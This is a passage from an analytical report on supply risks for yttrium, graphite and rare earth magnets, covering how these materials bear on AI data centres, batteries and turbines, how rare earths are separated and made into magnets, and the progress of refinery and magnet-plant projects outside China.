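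These companies have reason to reassure their investors, and coating suppliers who want government help have reason to sound alarmed. But the pattern makes sense, because several firms stand between the yttrium trader and the finished turbine, each with some stock, and suppliers serve their biggest customers first. The effects could still arrive later. 王 reports that in spring 2026 one large American company with military and civilian business was losing hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue a month for lack of Chinese rare earth licences, though neither the company nor the element has been publicly identified.

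The shortage has also hurt a supplier to China's chip industry. The Japanese company Mitsui Kinzoku opened a sales office in Shenyang in April 2026. It planned to buy Chinese yttrium, turn it into coating material in Fukuoka and sell that back to Chinese makers of chip equipment. By August its president was saying it had none to spare for China and might have to close the office.

Coating companies are already looking for substitutes for yttrium. Canada's National Research Council and its industrial partners are testing coating recipes from the 1970s and 1980s that contain no rare earths, according to Advance.hr's *Stari premazi kao zamjena za kineski itrij* (2026). The European supplier Oerlikon Metco already sells some products of this kind. American suppliers have so far tried substitutes mainly on less critical parts, which suggests that the hottest blades will be the last parts to get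 yttrium-free coatings. New supply is coming slowly, with Lynas planning to produce yttrium in Malaysia by 2028.

### Graphite

Natural flake ore contains 5 to 30% graphite, and mines concentrate it to between 75 and 97% carbon, according to IISD's *Commodity Profile Natural Graphite* (2026). Batteries need purer material, so processors grind the flakes into small spheres, purify them to about 99.95% carbon and coat them. The spherical material costs three to four times as much as the flake, according to Metalshub's *Battery Raw Materials*. Synthetic graphite is made by heating petroleum coke until its carbon atoms form graphite's crystal structure, which takes much more energy than processing natural graphite but gives a more consistent product.

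China's main strength in graphite is turning it into anode material, the powder that forms a battery's negative electrode. It has 97% of the world's capacity for this, according to pv magazine Australia's *China's clean tech manufacturing dominance a supply chain risk* (2026), which summarises an IEA report. The IEA counts only a handful of companies outside China that supply the main processing equipment. The ore is easier to get elsewhere. Miners produced about 1.8 million tonnes of natural graphite in 2025, and Brazil, Madagascar, Mozambique and Tanzania all mine tens of thousands of tonnes a year.

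The United States' supply of graphite anode material is less varied than its trade figures indicate. In the first eight months of 2025, it bought 55% of its imported anode material from China, 31% from Indonesia and 14% from South Korea. But Stewart reports that South Korea and Indonesia were the largest buyers of China's purified spherical graphite, and that a Chinese company had just opened a plant in Indonesia. A cutoff that included Chinese firms abroad would probably disrupt supplies from all three countries.

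The United States has a large synthetic graphite industry, which made 319,000 tonnes in 2022, according to Stewart's *Graphite*. That is nearly five times the annual rate at which the country was importing anode material in 2025. Much of the output goes into other products, such as electrodes for steel furnaces, and battery makers test new powders at length before accepting them. Still, the industry already has furnaces, coke and people who know how to use them.

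### What the graphite estimate counts

The IEA estimates that a halt in battery-grade graphite trade would put over $300 billion a year of output outside China at risk. Like the IEA's figure for rare earths, this is the value of downstream goods, not of the graphite itself. *Economic value of downstream production at risk from full export controls* (IEA, 2026) breaks the total down by sector. The rare earth figure includes direct product sales but excludes services that depend on those products, and the graphite figure presumably does the same.

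An estimate of this kind counts the full price of an electric car that can't leave the factory for lack of a battery. It is not a forecast of losses, because a carmaker would use up its stocks, build more petrol cars, or, if China had stopped exporting only graphite, buy finished cells from China.

The IEA also estimates that losing Chinese exports across the battery supply chain would cost electric car plants outside China $17 billion a month, or about $200 billion a year, with over half the loss in the European Union (Batteries International, 2026). This is similar in size to the graphite figure. The two are roughly consistent because this estimate covers a wider cutoff but only one industry.

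### The parts of an AI data centre

An AI processor is mainly silicon, so China's control of these four materials gives it little direct leverage over the chip's contents. Its leverage comes from their use in the machines that make the processor and in the equipment around it. Some claims about these dependences are well supported, while others rest on little more than a material's presence.

| Part | Material | Documented | Uncertain or only asserted |
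|---|---|---|---|
| Etching machines | Yttrium | Coatings need it; suppliers have run short | That chip plants will have to stop |
| Lasers in optical links | Gallium | Many use gallium arsenide | How much would stop without Chinese metal |
| Optical fibre | Germanium | Few alternatives in the best fibre | How much of it comes from China |
| Long-distance amplifiers | Erbium | The standard technology uses it | That a shortage would delay new links |
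| Power conversion | Gallium | Gallium nitride chips can do it | That data centres couldn't use silicon |
| Disk drives, fans and pumps | Rare earth magnets | The IEA lists data centres as exposed | How many would lack a substitute |
| On-site gas turbines | Yttrium | Blade coatings need it | That the shortage is delaying turbines |
| Backup batteries | Graphite | Lithium-ion batteries need it | That older battery types wouldn't do |

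Claims about erbium can start from a sound technical point and become exaggerated. 量子位's *两种小金属卡了AI脖子，中国供应链占主导*, based on a report from the engineering society IEEE, explains that light fades as it travels through fibre and must be amplified every few dozen to a hundred kilometres. Engineers amplify it with a short length of fibre that contains erbium. A laser excites the erbium atoms, and when a weakened signal passes, they release light that matches it. One such amplifier can boost many wavelengths at once without converting them to electricity.

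China produces nearly all the world's erbium, which is used in amplifiers for links between data centres. A shortage could make it harder to train one model across several distant sites, but it wouldn't stop anyone from building a large data centre on one site. 量子位 claims in its headline that China has AI by the throat, but it also points out that erbium doesn't matter for the short connections inside data centres and that other amplifiers exist. China has also suspended its licence rule for erbium, one of its October 2025 measures.

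Some shortages reported in the chip industry affect chips other than AI processors. According to Lampert, Chen and colleagues, American chipmakers were running low on scandium, another rare earth, in early 2026, and two industry sources described delays in getting licences. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis told them that major American manufacturers use scandium in components for "essentially every 5G smartphone and base station". A shortage of those components would be a serious problem for phone companies, but AI processors don't need them.

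A yttrium shortage is the best-documented danger to AI chips. Every advanced chip goes through etching machines many times, and those machines need replacement parts that contain yttrium. If the parts ran out, a plant could run its old ones for longer and accept more faulty chips, or keep the good parts for its most valuable products, including AI processors. Output of cheaper chips would therefore probably fall first, and only a deep and lasting shortage would affect AI processors.

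### Batteries and turbines

Batteries depend on China more heavily than any part of a data centre does. The IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* (2026) reports that world battery demand passed 1.5 terawatt-hours in 2025, over a third more than the year before, and that almost all the growth in graphite supply came from China. The IEA also reports that nearly all grid batteries rely on China for at least one step of production. Factories outside China could in theory have assembled enough cells to meet most of their own markets' demand in 2024, but the dependence is mainly in the earlier steps, especially making anodes.

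A battery takes very roughly a kilogram of graphite per kilowatt-hour, so a factory that makes 50 gigawatt-hours of batteries a year needs about 50,000 tonnes, or nearly a thousand tonnes a week. That is too much to smuggle unnoticed, and a few months' stock would take up a lot of space. The IEA's *Strengthening supply chains can improve resilience and reduce economic security risks* projects little change in where this kind of manufacturing takes place before the end of the decade.

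A graphite shortage would affect robots last. Ten million humanoids with two-kilowatt-hour batteries would need about 20,000 tonnes of graphite, less than a third of what the United States was importing as anode material in 2025. A government that gave robots priority could probably find that much, but it couldn't find enough for electric cars and grid storage as well. Grid storage matters for a buildout that relies on solar power.

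*The Hidden Supply Chain Risk in AI* (Bazilian, Matisek and Amoah, 2026) describes how large AI data centres need more electricity than many local grids can deliver, so developers are building their own gas-fired plants and competing for turbines. The paper describes American reliance on Chinese yttrium as a hidden risk in this boom. *Rare earth shortages worsen in US aerospace, chips despite trade truce*, in The Nation, notes that engines can't run without regular application of yttrium coatings. Repairs are also a concern, since existing turbines need new coatings during overhauls. But no turbine maker named here has reported a lost delivery. GE Vernova's statement that it had enough yttrium into 2026 is evidence against an immediate crisis, though it doesn't show what happened once that stock ran down.

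Wind power depends on magnet supply because many of the largest turbines have generators that turn directly with the blades and contain tonnes of NdFeB magnets. Manufacturers can also build turbines with a gearbox and a generator that needs no permanent magnets, as they did for years, but these are somewhat heavier and need more maintenance. A country could build fewer wind turbines and more solar panels, but this would replace its dependence on magnets with a larger dependence on solar wafers, because China has 95% of the world's capacity to make them.

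### Whether chips or energy are more exposed

Energy is more exposed than chips, mainly because of batteries. If graphite trade stopped completely, battery factories would probably start closing within months, and the shortage could last for years. Chipmakers need far smaller amounts of material, can pay almost any price for it, and can cheaply stockpile enough to last a long time. They could also secure the remaining gallium and germanium by outbidding buyers with less money or better alternatives.

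The order may be different for the part of the economy that matters most in an AI race. A country could lose much of its electric car production and still build data centres and a few million robots. A failure in etching machines or gas turbines would affect it much more directly, because either could limit how much AI it could run. Yttrium therefore deserves more attention than its small market suggests. It is the only one of the four whose shortage has already halted production at companies that supply both chipmakers and turbine makers. After more than a year and a half of restrictions, though, the damage further down the supply chain still looks limited. If it spreads, it will probably do so in 2027, when many stocks will have run low and Lynas's yttrium will not yet have arrived.

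Turbine makers could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing how much yttrium they hold and how many kilograms a large gas turbine needs when new and at each overhaul. If the whole industry outside China uses tens of tonnes a year, recycled coating powder and one modest refinery might meet its needs. If it uses hundreds, it will depend on Chinese licences until at least 2028. For chips, the figures needed are how long a coated part lasts in an etching machine and how many spares a large plant keeps, since a plant with two years of spares would be little affected by a one-year cutoff.

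A separate customs code for germanium tetrachloride would show whether American optical-fibre makers depend on China for it. For batteries, announced anode capacity matters less than how many tonnes of anode material cell makers outside China have tested, approved and bought each year from plants that use no Chinese graphite. If those purchases met a quarter of the cell makers' needs, governments could ration the material to robots, data centres and the most important grid storage, but if they met only a few per cent, governments would have to choose among those uses.

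## How rare earths are separated and made into magnets

A country cut off from Chinese magnets would have to separate its own rare earths, turn them into metal and make the magnets itself. Little of the science is secret, and companies in France, Japan and the United States did this work before China dominated it. But separation takes hundreds of nearly identical steps, and few firms outside China build the machines for the stages that follow.

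### Why neighbouring elements behave alike

Chemists usually separate two metals with a reaction that only one of them undergoes, but few such reactions exist for the rare earths. Lyon's University of Idaho dissertation, *Advances in Solvent Extraction* (2020), traces this to their electrons. Nearly every rare earth loses three electrons when it dissolves, which leaves ions with the same charge and the same outer shell. The elements differ mainly in the number of electrons in an inner shell, which takes no direct part in bonding.

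Rare earth ions differ slightly in size, shrinking by about 1% in radius from one element in the series to the next. This happens because each element has one more proton than the last, and the extra inner electron only partly shields the outer electrons from the added proton's pull. Smaller ions bind a little more strongly to other molecules, and separation plants rely on that difference.

Cerium is easier to separate than most rare earths because it can lose a fourth electron. Roasting the ore in air turns much of the cerium into a form that barely dissolves in acid, so refiners can leave it behind as a solid. Refiners also exploit a different unusual charge in europium. The four elements that magnet makers want offer no such shortcut.

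### Two liquids and a row of tanks

In solvent extraction, a refiner dissolves the mixed rare earths in acid and stirs the solution with kerosene containing an extractant, a compound that binds metal ions. The industry's standard extractant is an oily acid sold as P507 or PC88A. Some of each rare earth crosses into the kerosene, with slightly more of the heavier elements crossing than the lighter ones. When the stirring stops, the kerosene floats to the top and the refiner can draw off the two liquids separately.

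An element's distribution ratio, D, is its concentration in the kerosene divided by its concentration in the water. The separation factor of elements A and B is the ratio of their distribution ratios:

β = D_A / D_B

The average separation factor between neighbouring rare earths with P507 is 1.57, according to Lyon. If the water holds equal amounts of two neighbours, the kerosene above it holds them in a ratio of 61 to 39, which is far from pure.

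So refiners repeat the step many times. They build long rows of mixer-settlers, each of which has a chamber for stirring and a calm chamber where the liquids part. The kerosene flows along the row in one direction and the water in the other. Each ideal stage multiplies the ratio of A to B by β, so the smallest possible number of stages is:

N_min = ln(required enrichment) / ln(β)

The required enrichment is the ratio of A to B at one end of the row divided by the same ratio at the other end. If a refiner wants 99.9% pure A from one end and 99.9% pure B from the other, the ratio must go from 1:999 to 999:1, an enrichment of 999 × 999, or about 998,000. If β is 1.5, N_min is ln(998,000) / ln(1.5), or 13.8 / 0.405, which is about 34 stages. Chemical engineers use the same formula for distillation and call it the Fenske equation.

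Real circuits need more stages, because the formula assumes that the plant feeds all its output back into the row, leaving no product to sell. Zulkifli, Shoparwe and colleagues (2027), in *Flowsheet Design and Modelling for High Purity Praseodymium and Neodymium*, simulated a plant for Malaysian clay. They assumed a separation factor of 1.70 between praseodymium and neodymium and aimed for 99.99% purity. With those values, the formula gives a minimum of 35 stages, but their design needed 62. Real tanks also fall somewhat short of the equilibrium that such simulations assume.

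The plant can reach high purity only by feeding some of its finished product back into the row. To separate neodymium from praseodymium, for example, the first part of the row loads both into the kerosene with hardly any separation. In the next part, called scrubbing, the plant washes the kerosene with some of its finished neodymium solution. Neodymium binds slightly better, so it displaces the praseodymium back into the water. Finally, strong acid strips the neodymium out of the kerosene, and the kerosene returns to the start.

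Separation uses a lot of chemicals. Each rare earth ion that enters the kerosene releases three hydrogen ions into the water, and the added acid would soon stop the extraction. Plants therefore treat the extractant with ammonia or caustic soda beforehand. Lyon cites a 2014 estimate that Chinese refiners used 11 tonnes of hydrochloric acid, 2.4 tonnes of caustic soda and 120 tonnes of water for each tonne of rare earth oxide.

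### How many stages a plant needs

Published separation factors vary considerably, even for the same extractant. *Modelling the Selective Recovery of Praseodymium, Neodymium, Terbium, and Dysprosium* (Ahmat and Yunus, 2025) lists factors for P507 at a lower acidity than Lyon does. The table applies the formula to both sets, for 99.9% purity at both ends.

| Neighbouring pair | Factor in Lyon | Minimum stages | Factor in Ahmat and Yunus | Minimum stages |
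|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cerium and praseodymium | 1.09 | 160 | 1.03 | 467 |
| Praseodymium and neodymium | 1.17 | 88 | 1.10 | 145 |
| Neodymium and samarium | 2.00 | 20 | 1.76 | 24 |
| Gadolinium and terbium | 2.35 | 16 | 1.33 | 48 |
| Terbium and dysprosium | 1.62 | 29 | 1.26 | 60 |
| Dysprosium and holmium | 2.58 | 15 | 1.18 | 83 |

At the separation factor of 1.70 that Zulkifli and colleagues used, splitting praseodymium from neodymium would need a minimum of only 26 stages. An engineer relying on the literature could design a row with either 26 or 145 ideal stages for this pair, so the refiner has to measure how its own solution behaves at the acidity and concentrations it plans to use. One of the main gaps the IEA finds among refiners outside China is a lack of equilibrium data for many feeds, especially those from monazite and bastnaesite, the two main hard-rock minerals.

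The theory is much easier to get. The Chinese chemist Xu Guangxian worked out how to calculate the number of stages and the flows in such a row, and Ahmat and Yunus base their model on his published principles. A new refiner can use the same equations, but an established one has decades of measurements to put into them. Companies seldom share these measurements because most treat plant details as trade secrets.

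Refiners can avoid the hardest separations in the table. Magnet makers use neodymium and praseodymium as a mixture (NdPr), so refiners don't need to split the two for magnets. If roasting removed all the cerium, refiners would have to separate praseodymium from lanthanum instead, for which Lyon gives a separation factor of 1.42. That takes at least 39 stages, compared with 160 for separating praseodymium from cerium. *Separation of Rare-Earth Elements from Nitrate Solutions by Solvent Extraction* reports experiments with another extractant in which separating praseodymium took 56 steps from a mixture with cerium and 32 from one without it.

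Heavy rare earths are harder to separate than light ones, although the factors in the table don't show this. The IEA reports that they can take up to 40 times as many stages. One reason is that the refiner has to remove several close neighbours from dysprosium. Yttrium is probably the hardest to remove, because the clays contain far more of it than of dysprosium. Ahmat and Yunus give a separation factor of only 1.07 between the two, so separating them with P507 takes at least 204 stages. Refiners therefore need more than one extractant.

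Separation plants are large. Ahmat and Yunus calculate that a plant would need 379 stages to produce praseodymium, neodymium, terbium and dysprosium from Malaysian clay at about 99.99% purity, and would make only 56 tonnes a year in total. According to Lyon, the La Rochelle plant in France, which separated every rare earth, had 18 circuits and more than 1,100 mixer-settlers.

Mixer-settler tanks are simple, reliable and easy to scale up. Running a thousand of them together is harder, because the circuits feed one another and a change in the ore can upset the whole plant. The circuits are also slow to stabilize again, so an inexperienced operator may wait a long time to find out whether an adjustment helped.

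The choice of acid also has some effect on cost. Chinese plants mostly use hydrochloric acid, which they can keep in cheap PVC tanks. The IEA reports that most suppliers outside China have favoured nitric acid, which requires stainless steel tanks and stricter waste water treatment. The use of nitric acid seems to be mainly a European problem, since Lyon finds that American producers use hydrochloric acid almost exclusively. Acids and other reagents make up 15 to 25% of the cost of conversion, and they usually cost less in China.

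A better extractant could shorten the rows considerably. Lyon tested one called TODGA, which has separation factors about 50% higher among the light rare earths and doesn't need caustic soda. In a 24-stage trial, it separated neodymium and praseodymium from lanthanum and cerium, but not with the purity or recovery he wanted. The kerosene also couldn't carry enough metal at a time for commercial use. Other chemists are designing stiffer molecules that better distinguish ions of slightly different sizes. *Ligand Local Rigidity as a Quantitative Descriptor of Lanthanide Size Selectivity* describes this approach. None of these extractants is ready to replace P507, but a laboratory discovery in separation could make existing Chinese experience less valuable.

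### From oxide to metal

Refiners turn light rare earth oxides into metal by molten-salt electrolysis. Rare earth oxides hold their oxygen too tightly for refiners to remove it by heating them with coal, as ironmakers do with ore. Instead, workers dissolve the oxide in molten fluoride salts at roughly 1,050°C and pass a large current through the bath. Oxygen combines with the carbon of one electrode and leaves as gas, while liquid metal forms at the other and collects in a crucible. Aluminium smelters work on much the same principle.

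Electricity is one of the largest costs of this step. The IEA says that the designs of the most efficient cells are closely guarded and not widely available outside China. Lacking these designs is a serious problem for a company that has to match Chinese prices, but less of one for a government that has lost its supply and would gladly pay more for power, as long as somebody can build the less efficient cells.

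Dysprosium and terbium melt at temperatures more than 300°C higher than neodymium, and producers usually make them differently, by heating a compound of the metal with calcium, which takes the rare earth's place in the compound and frees the metal. They do this in vacuum induction furnaces, which very few companies make and which need a lot of adapting for each plant.

The IEA found that equipment for metallisation, alloying and magnet making from outside China could cost 5 to 12 times as much as Chinese equipment and often took two to three times as long to arrive. The suppliers mostly build furnaces and presses for other industries. They have to resize their machines for rare earths, and they sell too few to make them cheaply. China's 2023 ban on exporting rare earth technology makes these costs and delays harder to avoid.

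### From metal to magnet

Magnet makers melt the rare earth metal with iron, boron and small amounts of other elements, such as gallium. If the mixture cools slowly, crystals of soft iron form and spoil the magnet. To prevent this, they use strip casting, in which the melt runs onto a cold spinning wheel and freezes almost at once into thin flakes. Few companies outside China supply strip casters.

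The magnet maker next turns the flakes into powder. Hydrogen gas makes them swell and crumble, and a jet mill then blows the pieces against one another until they are a few thousandths of a millimetre across. Powder this fine can catch fire in air, so the maker has to keep oxygen out until the magnet has left the furnace. Jet mills are available outside China at a higher price.

Most of the particles are now single crystals, and each magnetises easily in only one direction. A press compacts the powder in a strong magnetic field, which lines the particles up. A poorly aligned magnet will be weak even if its metal is very pure. The few suppliers of alignment presses outside China charge about ten times as much as Chinese ones, the IEA reports, and their designs are noticeably less advanced.

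The pressed block is then sintered in a vacuum furnace at a little over 1,000°C. Material rich in neodymium melts between the grains and draws them together, shrinking the block until it is almost fully dense. Too little heat leaves pores, while too much makes the grains grow, so the magnet loses its magnetism more easily. The best schedule depends on the alloy, the powder and the size of the block, and makers find it largely by trial and error. The IEA describes major gaps in this kind of knowledge outside China.

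After sintering, workers cut the blocks to shape, coat them against rust and magnetise them. Precision cutting machines are available outside China, but few firms outside China have learned to run them fast enough with acceptable results. Cutting also produces a lot of scrap. Most of the world's recycled rare earths come from such manufacturing scrap, most of which is in China because the magnet factories are there.

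Up to the metal stage, rare earths trade more or less like other commodities, and a refiner might sell slightly impure oxide at a discount. A finished magnet, however, is made in the shape and magnetic strength required by a particular motor, so a magnet maker that gets the process slightly wrong can't sell its output at a discount to another buyer.

Japan still has much of the missing experience. It made about 5% of the world's sintered magnets in 2024 and concentrated on the most advanced grades. A rival with Japanese help would start with a working industry, but that industry is small and its engineers are already busy.

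### Putting heavy rare earths only where they help

A hot magnet weakens because small regions inside it reverse their magnetic direction. The reversal usually starts at the surface of a grain, where the crystal is least regular. Dysprosium makes the reversal harder to start but also reduces the magnet's strength, because its own magnetism opposes that of the iron. Ideally, the dysprosium would sit only in a thin shell around each grain.

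The older method of making magnets heat-resistant adds dysprosium to the melt, which spreads it through every grain. In grain boundary diffusion, the maker coats a sintered magnet with a dysprosium or terbium compound and heats it again. The neodymium-rich material between the grains melts and carries the heavy rare earth inwards, and only the outer layer of each grain absorbs it. The maker can reach the same heat grade with about half the dysprosium. Diffusion works best in magnets a few millimetres thick, because the dysprosium doesn't travel much further than that.

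This process has the clearest equipment gap in the chain. The IEA's 2026 outlook reports that only one company outside China supplies the equipment, at more than ten times the Chinese cost and with a longer wait. Its rare earth report adds that patents cover much of the process and that several companies are already in court over them.

The price would do little to discourage a government that feared losing a robot race, and it could set the patents aside in an emergency. The single supplier is more worrying, because if it can't expand, new magnet plants will have to use the older, more wasteful method.

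### Unwanted cerium and lanthanum

Rare earths do not occur in the proportions that buyers want, which the trade calls the balance problem or the basket problem. In ore from Mountain Pass, a mine in California, nearly half of the rare earth content is cerium and about a third is lanthanum, according to Lyon. Neodymium and praseodymium (NdPr) together make up 16%. For every tonne of NdPr, the mine digs up about five tonnes of other rare earths, which mostly go into catalysts and glass polish.

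Magnets account for nearly all the value of the rare earth market, so sales of NdPr have to cover nearly all of a producer's costs. If a robot boom doubled demand for NdPr, miners would also produce far more cerium and lanthanum than anyone needs, and their prices would fall further. The IEA warns that producers without a market for cerium and lanthanum may find it hard to make money on magnet elements too. A government could buy and store the surplus or pay refiners to discard it.

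The problem is much worse for heavy rare earths. Together, including samarium and yttrium, they make up less than 1.5% of the rare earths at Mountain Pass, and dysprosium and terbium are about 4% of that heavy group. A thousand tonnes of rare earths from this ore would contain enough NdPr for about 174,000 robots at Alden's midpoint, but enough heavy rare earths for only about 15,000.

If these proportions still hold, MP Materials, which owns the Mountain Pass mine, would have to process roughly 350,000 tonnes of the mine's rare earths a year to make the 200 tons of dysprosium and terbium it plans. That is far more than the world consumes, so most of the material will have to come from stockpiles or other deposits. The American mine can do a lot to secure the supply of light rare earths, but a separation plant beside it isn't enough to secure the supply of dysprosium.

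Clay deposits have a higher share of the heavy magnet elements, and China and Myanmar together mined about 83% of these elements in 2024. Myanmar alone mined over 40% of the world's dysprosium and terbium, largely in informal operations that send their output to China for refining. Deposits in Brazil, Laos and Malaysia are the obvious alternatives.

### Waste and radioactivity

Many hard-rock ores contain thorium and uranium, which processing concentrates in a smaller, more radioactive mass of waste. Monazite is the worst of the common minerals in this respect. Its waste needs lined storage and monitoring long after the mine has closed, and some countries have no licensed site for it. Brazil classes such residues as radioactive waste that only its nuclear commission may dispose of, and the IEA says that exporting them is currently the only way to get rid of them.

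Mining clays largely avoids the radioactivity but causes other damage. Miners often pump ammonium sulphate solution into a hillside to wash the rare earths out, and it can carry ammonium and heavy metals into rivers and groundwater. Separation plants also produce acidic, salty waste water and solvent fumes.

Companies can manage most of this if they pay for it. The IEA estimates that the early chemical treatment of ore costs between 2.5 and 10 times as much outside China, mainly because of stricter environmental rules, more expensive chemicals and energy, and the handling of radioactive by-products. A government could remove part of this cost gap by relaxing the rules in an emergency, but people who live near the plants would probably strongly oppose it.

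### How production moved to China

The United States once led the industry. The Mountain Pass mine began producing rare earths in 1952 and expanded in the 1960s, when television makers wanted europium for the red in colour screens. Lyon describes it as the world's leading producer for nearly 30 years. Its output fell in the late 1990s, and it stopped mining in 2002 because of Chinese competition and environmental restrictions.

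Chinese producers had a cost advantage. At Baotou, in Inner Mongolia, rare earths come from an iron ore mine, so iron sales cover much of the cost of digging, roads and power lines. Producers also saved money by polluting. Lyon argues that many foreign operations kept costs down by disposing of waste in ways American regulators would not have allowed.

The Chinese government helped with cheap energy, land and research grants. It introduced mining quotas in 2006 and later concentrated them in a few state-owned groups. The quotas came too late to explain the closure of Mountain Pass, but they gave the government control over an industry that had been fairly scattered. When China limited exports from 2009, prices rose abroad, and foreign magnet makers had more reason to move to China.

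High prices also led Molycorp to reopen its Mountain Pass mine in 2012, as part of a modernisation that cost more than $1.5 billion. But prices collapsed, the new plant had production problems, and Molycorp filed for bankruptcy in 2015. American investors bought Mountain Pass in 2017 with backing from the Chinese-owned company Shenghe, and for some years the mine sent its concentrate overseas for separation.

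Magnet making left the United States partly through the sale of Magnequench, a company General Motors set up to make the neodymium magnets it had helped invent in the early 1980s. In 1995 General Motors sold the company to a group of investors that included two Chinese firms, and over the following decade the new owners closed the American factories and moved production to China.

General Motors' sale of its magnet business in 1995 explains only a small part of China's present position, though it is famous in Washington. Japan still made nearly half of the world's sintered magnets in 2005, so most of the share China has gained since then came from Japan. As magnet production grew in China, so did the Chinese firms that supply its furnaces, grinders and presses, while equipment makers elsewhere had few magnet factories left to sell to.

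## How fast refineries and magnet plants can be built elsewhere

Based on recent projects outside China, building a new refinery takes about five years. A new magnet plant takes two to five, including the time customers need to approve its magnets. Firms that already run a separation plant have added dysprosium and terbium production in about a year. In an emergency, allied countries could probably build a useful magnet industry in two to three years, though they might still lack enough heavy rare earth ore to supply it.

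### MP Materials

MP Materials is building every step from mine to magnet, so its timeline is the most informative. It began separating NdPr at its California mine in 2023. According to Griffin, it made 1,018 tonnes in the third quarter of 2026, up from 721 tonnes in the same quarter a year earlier (MP Materials, 2025). After three years, the plant is producing at a rate of about 4,100 tonnes a year, two thirds of the 6,075 tonnes the company plans to make (Wu, 2025, *Unpacking the Department of Defense and MP Materials Critical Minerals Partnership*).

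Separating heavy rare earths has taken longer. The Pentagon chose MP Materials in February 2022 to design and build a plant for this, according to the company's annual report (MP Materials, 2026). The first circuits were running by November 2026. If commercial production starts by the end of the year, as the company expects, the plant will have taken nearly five years. Michael Rosenthal, the chief operating officer, warned investors that a minor disruption in a separation circuit can take weeks to work through.

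The plant may also run short of material because MP Materials' ore is so poor in heavy rare earths. Even if the company mined 60,000 tonnes of rare earths a year, as it hopes to, it could recover less than 20 tonnes of dysprosium, according to *MP Materials Corporation-Department of Defense Partnership* (Kannan, Handler and Lange, 2025). It has also stockpiled several hundred tons of mixed heavy concentrate from past production, but 500 tons of it would yield only about 20 tons of dysprosium and terbium. Most of the 200 tonnes a year the company plans to make has to come from recycled magnets and other companies' mines.

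MP Materials began work on its first magnet plant, in Fort Worth, Texas, in February 2022. It started making metal there in 2024, added alloy in 2025 and made its first magnets that December. General Motors then spent most of a year testing them. MP Materials has completed that approval process and expects to ship its first saleable magnets by the end of 2026, but its chief financial officer, Ryan Corbett, expects sales to stay modest until the second half of 2027. Deliveries to Apple should also start in 2027.

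The Fort Worth plant is meant to reach 3,000 tonnes of magnets a year. At 3.25 kg a robot, the middle of Alden's range, that is enough for about 900,000 humanoids. A second Texas plant, called 10X, would add 7,000 tonnes, enough for more than 2 million. MP Materials bought the site for 10X in April 2026 and had started construction by August, according to its quarterly filing (MP Materials, 2026). It plans to begin commissioning the plant in late 2028, so full output is unlikely before 2029.

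A lack of money isn't currently slowing MP Materials. It had $1.45 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, after spending $308 million on plant and equipment in six months, according to its second-quarter results (MP Materials, 2026).

### Lynas and the other refiners

Using an existing plant can save a lot of time. In mid-2024, Lynas announced that it would separate dysprosium and terbium at its refinery in Malaysia, and it made its first dysprosium oxide in May 2025. The refinery already had trained operators, waste treatment and a supply of partly processed material. Its quarterly output has since varied widely, so running the new circuits steadily may be harder than starting them.

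The company's American project went worse. The Pentagon awarded Lynas a $258 million contract towards a heavy rare earth refinery in Texas, which Lynas hoped to open by mid-2026. In 2025, after trouble over waste water and rising costs, Lynas warned that it might never build the refinery.

The Belgian company Solvay had an old plant at La Rochelle in France, where it had stopped separating rare earths from ore in the 2000s. It resumed work there on neodymium and praseodymium after China's April 2025 controls and added samarium, dysprosium and terbium in 2026, according to the Associated Press report *US faces new pressure to build weapons without China's rare earth magnets* (Tang, Funk and Ngowi, 2026). Solvay hasn't disclosed the plant's tonnages, so the operation may be small.

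Iluka is building a refinery from scratch in Western Australia, and it is taking longer. When the Australian government agreed to finance the project in 2022, Iluka expected to open the refinery in 2025, but it is still unfinished.

A refinery's output has to be turned into metal before a magnet plant can use it. The American company Phoenix Tailings plans to build a large separation and metallisation plant with a $500 million Pentagon loan, and told the Associated Press in August 2026 that construction would take 14 to 18 months. If it keeps to that schedule, the plant will open around the end of 2027. But Phoenix is scaling up from a small refinery in a New Hampshire office park, and companies in this industry have often missed such dates.

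| Project | Start of work | Target | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MP Materials, dysprosium and terbium | February 2022 | Mid-2026 | First circuits running, commercial output due by year end |
| MP Materials, first magnet plant | February 2022 | End of 2025 | First magnets made December 2025, first sales due by year end |
| MP Materials, 10X magnet plant | July 2025 (agreement) | 2028 | Under construction, commissioning due late 2028 |
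| MP Materials, samarium and gadolinium | August 2025 (loan) | First half of 2028 | On schedule, according to the company |
| Lynas, dysprosium and terbium in Malaysia | Mid-2024 | 2025 | Made 62 tonnes in the year to June |
| Iluka refinery | 2022 | 2025 | 65% complete |
| Phoenix Tailings, large plant | 2026 | About the end of 2027 | Still to be built |

### Other magnet makers

Two other magnet plants opened in 2025. Vacuumschmelze, a German company, opened one in South Carolina in November, about two years after signing a supply contract with General Motors in 2023. Neo Performance Materials, a Canadian company, opened one in Estonia in September, about two years after construction began. Each has a planned initial capacity of about 2,000 tonnes a year. Both companies moved faster than MP Materials, probably because Vacuumschmelze had made magnets in Germany for decades and Neo already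 worked with magnetic powders, while MP Materials was a mining company that had to learn how to make magnets.

Japan's main producers, Shin-Etsu, Proterial and TDK, have an even greater advantage because carmakers already use their magnets. They could avoid much of the trial and error by expanding their own plants or sending engineers to new ones. South Korea is further behind. The IEA expects the United States to lead new production of metals, alloys and magnets outside China, with smaller contributions from Europe, Japan, South Korea and Vietnam.

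### Gallium, germanium and graphite

The most promising gallium project is an addition to an alumina refinery in Western Australia owned by the American company Alcoa. The American, Australian and Japanese governments are backing it, and it is designed to produce 100 tonnes a year. That is more than American companies use, even counting the gallium in imported wafers. The idle plants in Europe and Asia could supply about another 100 tonnes a year.

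The largest plan to produce germanium in the United States comes from Korea Zinc, a South Korean smelting company. It intends to build a complex in Tennessee that would refine zinc and other metals and recover germanium and gallium as by-products, with operations starting in stages from 2029. The timing for both therefore depends on when a very large zinc smelter is built.

Customers can take a long time to approve material from a new plant. The Australian company Syrah began making graphite anode material in Louisiana in 2024, with Tesla as its main customer. In 2025 Tesla gave notice that Syrah had failed to supply acceptable samples, which Syrah disputed, and the two companies repeatedly extended the deadline. Syrah had a finished plant and a contract but still couldn't sell its main product to Tesla. The plant's capacity of about 11,000 tonnes a year is less than a quarter of what one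 large battery factory needs.

### The Pentagon's agreement with MP Materials

In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to support MP Materials on terms that no American mineral producer had received before. Wu and Kannan and colleagues set out the main clauses:

- The Pentagon buys $400 million of preferred stock, which it can convert into ordinary shares. It also receives a ten-year warrant to buy more. Together these could give it 15% of the company and make it the largest shareholder.
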